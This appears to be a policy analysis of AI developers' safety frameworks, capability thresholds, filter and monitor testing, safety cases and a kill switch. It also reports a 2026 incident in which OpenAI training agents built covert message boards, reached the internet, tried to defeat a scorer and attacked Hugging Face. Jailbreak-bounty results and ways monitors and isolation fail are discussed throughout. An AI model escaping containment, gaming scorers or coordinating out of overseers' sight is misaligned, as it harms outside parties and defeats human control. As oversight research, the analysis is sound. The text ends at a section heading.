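In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) narrowly sided with Anthropic. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but its verdict on the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

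A stronger objection is that Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it had required a long and costly pause. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing it then may have been prudent, but it means nobody found out whether the pledge would have worked, or whether a public pause by one leading developer might have put pressure on the others.

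The new arrangement does give outsiders more to examine. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had set out its reasoning. Version 3.2, published in April, also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a risk report, and a veto over the choice of reviewers. The trustees hold these powers under the company's policy, which it has revised twice since then.

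### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. Other companies instead have clauses that let them relax their requirements when a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real restrictions, and the announcement would at least leave a public record.

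Meta's definition of its thresholds has a similar effect. The thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so once a competitor releases a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model might not reach them.

The reasoning behind both clauses is sound for one company at one moment, because if dangerous help is already freely available, withholding a slightly weaker version protects almost nobody. But when several companies reason this way, the least careful developer sets the baseline for the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. A company also has to judge how good its competitor's safeguards are, usually without seeing them, and it benefits from judging them to be poor.

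### One threshold in full: AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first developer known to have told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its own research. Developers worry that if models help build better models, every other dangerous ability will arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare safeguards for each one.

Under Version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost no more than five times as high. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

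1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
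3. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds, because it means fitting two years' gains into one, and those gains multiply. If a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and its methods become three times as efficient, its combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, since researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic clarified the point in April because readers could interpret Version 3.0 either way.

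Until February, the policy also had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. The current text covers sabotage by models inside AI companies separately. It has no equivalent early threshold for automated research, though Anthropic writes that adding one "may be sensible".

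#### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the following months, though they didn't all measure the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate or finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
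| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

In late October, a month after it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic still told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed outside check. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

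METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the calculation included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku card.

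The interval around the 1.9 estimate is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. It also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only one method of calculation. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

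According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index has weaknesses. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

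METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but seemed insufficient to explain why it lasted. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight, and they fit poorly with a company-wide doubling unless something other than individual effort limits most research.

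#### The evidence readers cannot see

METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a "roadmap" and increase the risks that worried METR, as well as harm Anthropic commercially. The safety argument is reasonable, but it is hard for outsiders to assess because the same redactions protect the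 company's lead.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and an admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A reader of the public version would reasonably have thought that the company was further from the threshold, and more certain about it, than it was.

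In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

#### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

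Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' report. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed".

The policy's wording supports her more than the figure of 1.9 alone does. Anthropic needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling, and the link to automation need only be plausible. METR had also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, although it wasn't confident about this. Someone who expects a rate of 1.9 to keep rising should conclude that Anthropic has met the first condition. The best argument against her concerns the baseline. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much, so the true ratio would be lower if METR used an unusually slow period.

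McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic gave its first formal answer sooner, in an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The determination was therefore consistent with the company's statement in the Mythos 5.2 card, dated the day before, that the model itself did not appear to meet the threshold.

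It makes sense to use forecasts because benchmark scores improve only after the research that improved them, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Anthropic had already acknowledged on 2 November that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But forecasts are the hardest evidence for outsiders to check, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

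Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and to examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It also promises a risk report on these efforts, with at least one outside reviewer. For the industry, it recommends a much stricter standard at this threshold, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even an insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use a model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Under the pledge it dropped in February, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before training or deploying any model capable of catastrophic harm. In November it told investors that it was still "evaluating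 the implications".

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds. The law covers internal use as well as public release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

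A $1 million fine is small for these companies. It would cover about twelve minutes of Anthropic's cloud computing commitments at $45 billion a year, the low end of their range. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety policy could hurt it in other ways.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

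The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Developers that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so a developer whose model reaches the highest level has to define a new one. The code is voluntary, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's obligations up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

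Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under Californian law. A court could establish that a company skipped a test it had said it "will" run, but a breach of "aim to" would be much harder to prove, and a breach of "may" almost impossible. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write weaker promises. It also lets them change their frameworks, provided they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would have exposed a change like Anthropic's in February but not prevented it.

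Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so it is unclear whether the company could be penalized under that law for breaking a promise made only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Securities law may have had a more visible effect, since investors can sue over errors in a prospectus. Anthropic revised its paragraph on the research threshold twice in about two weeks. Two days after the second revision, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

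## What tests of operational controls measure

Anthropic promises to keep filters against biological misuse at least as good as its current ones. Only testing can show whether those filters stop anyone. Each test measures the failure rate of one version of one control, on the kinds of request or task that the testers chose.

### The main controls and where they run

| Control | Harm it should prevent | Public products | Internal use |
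|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model helps with a dangerous request | Yes | Usually, though staff also test versions that refuse less |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | A user obtains instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack | Yes | Less often |
| Account checks and tiered access | A stranger uses the riskiest functions | Yes | As limits on which staff may use a model |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | An agent steals data, breaks into a computer or disables a safeguard | Yes | Yes |
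| Isolation of test environments | A model in training or testing reaches outside computers | In a lighter form, for some agents | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | A thief runs the model without any of the other controls | Yes | Yes |

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it examples of good answers and then rewarding answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, acknowledges in its report on safeguards that this changes the model's behavior but does not remove its abilities. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data. However, the biology needed to make a weapon is often also needed to make a vaccine, and a model can sometimes infer what its developer left out.

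A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. It can block a request even when the main model would have complied. Developers mostly put filters on public products, because the people they want to stop are customers. Account checks serve the same purpose by establishing who a customer is and limiting some functions to approved organisations. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) accordingly classes access control as a "deployment-level" measure.

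Monitoring tracks an agent's actions over a whole task. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions and any of its reasoning that is visible to them.

Isolation limits the damage a misbehaving model can do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. After release,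 a model needs wider access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on how the model was trained.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without filters, account checks or monitors, and could train it to stop refusing. Protecting the weights involves encryption and limits on staff access. This protection is the hardest of these controls to measure because nobody can stage thousands of realistic thefts. The Frontier Model Forum leaves organisational security out of its report.

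### Two generations of one filter

Filters against weapons questions have some of the best published results. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test of about 10,000 artificial attacks on a Claude model, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

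The filters also blocked some legitimate requests. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the Claude website, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running them added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce answers.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design against newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design checks a request and its answer separately, while an "exchange" filter checks them together. In the two-stage version, a filter that uses little compute screens every conversation and sends about 10% of them to a more accurate filter.

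Anthropic offered rewards to outside testers who could find a single strategy that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the eight. A strategy worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer.

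| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | About 0.3 |

Testers send many queries while they develop one strategy, and a strategy that works can be reused, so these rates don't measure the share of attacks blocked. For example, finding 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries doesn't mean that the filter stopped all but 13 attacks.

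The improvement is also less certain than the halved rate suggests. If the older and exchange designs were equally good, chance alone would give the exchange filter two or fewer of their 15 combined vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two-stage test used different questions and a different reward scheme, so its results are even harder to compare. The counts alone don't establish that the exchange design is better, though it probably is, because it gives the filter information that the older one lacked.

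The evidence on cost is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues built a final version that also uses signals from inside the main model, which add almost no computation because the model produces them anyway. This version cost one fortieth as much to run as the exchange filter. If the older filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, this one would add about 1%. The team ran it in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of conversations. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions.

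Anthropic's own staff ran both studies on a product the company sells, but they published the number of vulnerabilities and the testing effort, so others can check calculations like the one above.

### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds. Let *p* be the true probability that an attempt succeeds. The probability of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

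(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A filter that lets through one attack in a thousand would still block every attack in a test of 3,000 about 5% of the time. If people later made a million comparable attempts, up to 1,000 could succeed and still be consistent with that clean result. Dividing three by the number of attacks in a clean test gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would therefore take about three million test attacks, all of them blocked.

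Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the developer's risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tolerating a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year, and that one in a hundred of those that get past the safeguards leads to damage. The safeguards could then acceptably let through about 1% of attempts, and roughly 300 tests without a failure would support that rate. If attackers made 100,000 attempts a year, the same tolerance for damage would require about 30,000 tests without a failure.

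Other industries accept much smaller risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Proving this with test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Aircraft engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail, then use diagrams of how those failures could combine to estimate the risk to the whole plane. AI developers can try the same with layers of safeguards, but they know far less about how the layers fail together.

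### Why most alerts can be false

A filter can be accurate on both harmful and harmless requests and still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that the filter catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About 10,000 of its roughly 10,100 alerts would then be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
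| Harmless requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Of roughly 10,095 alerts, 95 (0.94%) are correct, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate on harmless requests produces far more alerts than the harmful ones can.

Reviewing every alert would take a person about 840 hours at five minutes each. Lowering the rate of wrong flags to 0.05% would halve the work, but fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

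Adding a slower filter to review the alerts helps more. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct alerts and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones. That would leave about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so nearly half would be right, but the system would miss about five more harmful requests. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, if one filter wrongly flags a pharmacology student's question, the other may well do the same.

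False alarms do more harm when an alert can stop work. In its training guidelines, published in September 2026, OpenAI asks for monitors with high "recall", meaning that they catch nearly all of the kinds of misbehaviour they look for. Raising a monitor's recall usually means more false alarms. OpenAI also calls for a training run to pause automatically when nobody responds to a priority alert in time. A false alarm can therefore leave computers idle and delay an experiment, which gives managers a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. A developer that publishes only its monitor's recall leaves out the false alarm rate, which readers need to judge whether the monitor is practical for staff to use.

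### Opponents who learn from the test

The calculation with 3,000 tests treats every attempt as a random draw from the same pool. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, repeat it when it works, and can share it with others. A filter might stop every attack for 99 hours, then stop almost nothing from people who know a general method that somebody finds in the hundredth. An average over the hundred hours would not describe how well the filter worked before or after that discovery.

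Time to discovery is therefore more informative than the share of attempts blocked. Testers found four strategies that worked on all eight questions against the older filters, and reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each. They found one such strategy against the exchange filter, which took 100 hours to find. But the time depends on who is searching. Experts outside the reward programme eventually found general ways past the two-stage filter that no participant had found.

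A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. All 3,000 results could then be clean even though the model might behave worse in real work. OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to track this recognition and set the levels of it that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

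OpenAI tests isolation by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks because the models can adapt. But the model in training may become more capable than the models testing its isolation, so the guidelines recommend also using intermediate versions saved from the training run.

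Tests can also be too short. After its long-running model escaped a sandbox during internal use, OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match the mix and length of real tasks. Models that did better on tests it built from failures like this one also behaved more safely in use. However, OpenAI can build such a test only after someone has observed the failure.

### From test results to a safety case

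A safety case connects results like these to a decision. It has a claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step, and it should list the conditions under which it lapses. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the argument concerns a given operational context. A case for a chatbot that answers questions therefore doesn't cover the same model once it can run code.

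Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

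The guidelines cover three technical layers, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring. Here is how they might support one invented claim.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During this training run, the model will not gain access to any computer outside the research cluster. |
| Argument | Its training makes an attempt unlikely. Isolation should defeat an attempt if one occurs. If isolation fails, monitoring should detect the escape early enough for staff to stop the run. |
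| Evidence | Alignment tests, repeated break-out attempts by strong models, the share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch, and timed shutdowns |
| Conditions for lapse | Somebody finds a new flaw in the isolation software, the model becomes much more capable than the versions tested, or monitoring stops. |

Writing the case this way lets a reader see which assumptions to question. If separate tests show that isolation fails in 1% of attempts and monitoring misses 5% of escapes, one attempt in 2,000 gets past both, but only if the failures are unrelated. The evidence should therefore include tests of both layers together, against the same capable opponent.

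OpenAI also specified who must challenge the case, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

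OpenAI also proposes having a plan ready to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. It would keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and give internal overseers, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the case. Auditors would get enough access to check the case's claims.

Individual vetoes improve on a process in which one executive weighs everyone's advice, because a single doubter can stop a run. But all the people with vetoes are managers, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also worries that an argument that addresses known dangers one by one can omit the danger that matters. He thinks the full list of measures is worth carrying out but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

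Mowshowitz would count an incident whenever a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would also provide more data than counting only successful escapes, which are rare. Blocked attempts show how often the model tries to get past its safeguards and how heavily the company depends on those safeguards working.

Anthropic published sketches of safety-case arguments in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and said a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It also thought a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's guidelines tell a developer what to examine and who may object, but they don't set such a limit, so two reviewers could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the run should proceed.

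#### Connecting the case to an off switch

In November, OpenAI linked its safety cases to a system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Each time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If staff or a monitoring system withdraws that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds.

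OpenAI's *Control Room* post says that the system connects every research job that uses model output. If Control Room breaks down, the models refuse all requests. This design is sensible because a failure stops the work instead of silently leaving it unprotected, which gives researchers a reason to get the safeguard repaired.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a problem, and that staff then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. At those limits, a stop would take about an hour, and the 35 seconds would be around 1% of it. An agent that can break into a computer in minutes could do a great deal in that hour, so faster detection and decisions would help far more than cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

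Control Room's design is also easier to check than its performance. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### What a good score leaves open

A good test supports a conclusion about a particular version of a control while it is running. Anthropic's results are good evidence that its filters made it much harder for outside testers to get detailed answers about weapons. They don't show whether the filters run on every service that offers the model. A company could accurately report a 99% block rate while an older service or a trusted customer's account has no filter. A company may also reduce safeguards deliberately, as OpenAI had for a test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

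Coverage therefore needs its own evidence, such as a complete list of where a model runs and a record of which controls were on in each place and when. In November, OpenAI wrote that it monitored its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, and in all internal deployments that use tools. The claim about deployments that use tools is specific enough for an auditor to check. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the earlier worked example showed that this difference can matter more than the quality of the monitor.

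Results from public products also transfer poorly to internal use. Anthropic's studies used customer traffic and questions about weapons, which reveal little about whether an agent working for the company's own researchers will copy data it shouldn't. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that dangers now appeared during development itself. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines address part of this, but they cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI relies on a separate safety review for the later stage, in which employees use the model for practical work.

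No test can show that a company will keep a control that becomes expensive, though a cheaper control is easier to keep. Cunningham and colleagues write that the refusals and computing cost of the 2025 filters limited their practicality. Executives have little reason to remove a filter that costs about 1% as much as running the model. They have more reason to remove OpenAI's monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Monitoring $500 million of computing a year would cost about $100 million, and a manager who switched it off would see the saving immediately.

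InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that the first shared limit on capability should depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. The leaders wrote that the company had lost ground to competitors by pausing training to work on safety, and that it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

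## What the incidents of 2026 show about all three

The pauses that OpenAI's leaders were defending began after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By then OpenAI had a board committee overseeing safety, a published safety framework, and monitors on some of its work. None of these prevented the attack, although OpenAI's staff came across signs of trouble three times beforehand.

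Most of the detail about those occasions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also investigated, but concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what staff knew and decided in May and June.

### The warnings that staff saw

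The trouble began with training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Some required files from the internet, which the agents weren't allowed to access. On 12 May, one agent left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

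Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's summary of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), does not name the team or explain whether it could have halted a training run. OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how staff had responded to early warnings and passed them on. It also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the rules in May were presumably vague or missing.

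On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious traffic inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

This was the clearest missed chance. Two weeks before the attack, the tool detected the activity, its alert reached people who could respond, and they correctly identified the source. A better detector would have added little. The staff's advice may have been understandable, because a hacking test produces alarming traffic even when it is going well. But they had no written trigger requiring a halt when agents communicated across separate tests. OpenAI began developing such triggers after the attack.

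Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked the package service offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to its supplier. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

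The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. An internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had described it in June, but the leaders treated the problem as a compromised service they could repair. If they had known that agents had been coordinating for weeks, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off. OpenAI's accounts do not attribute the restart to any particular person.

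The June alert, the July outage, the start of the attack and the alert that eventually exposed the attack all fell on weekends. That may be a coincidence, but it shows why the person on call needs both the authority to stop a test and a rule that favours stopping it.

### The attack and the week after it

On 8 July, OpenAI launched new ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents, and one of them soon set up another message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main driver was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

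OpenAI's choice of tasks contributed to this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found a way to generate correct answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated scorer to reject those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

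Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack while it was happening, although the agents' written reasoning contained plenty of evidence. One agent described the activity as "arguably unauthorized", and several refused to take part. OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved. In June, staff had received an alert but let the test continue. The newer 30-minute rule for serious alarms addresses that failure more directly than the monitors do.

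According to The Decoder, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Their activity set off an alert on 19 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By the end of 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly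 the next day.

OpenAI's detection was partly luck, because the activity that triggered the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face finished tracing the intruder.

OpenAI also took days to shut down the models after deciding to stop them. It began halting the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July they found another version from that family still running. The off switch that OpenAI described in November can end a job within 35 seconds, but only if the company knows that the job exists.

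### Which written rule applied

The safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on tests like ExploitGym, which help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The framework therefore offered the least protection while staff were still measuring how dangerous a model was.

The framework's safeguards for a model at the Critical level might have applied anyway, because they also cover development. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives it no capability level. OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model on 7 August, in reference to Astra.

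The framework's rule on large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability might also have applied. Tens of thousands of agents is a large number, but a company could argue that a test isn't "use". Since the attack, OpenAI has said it will extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

The Safety and Security Committee's explicit power to halt releases did not help in these incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Nothing in the company's accounts suggests that the committee knew about the May sightings, the June alert or the July outage at the time.

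### Anthropic's four intrusions

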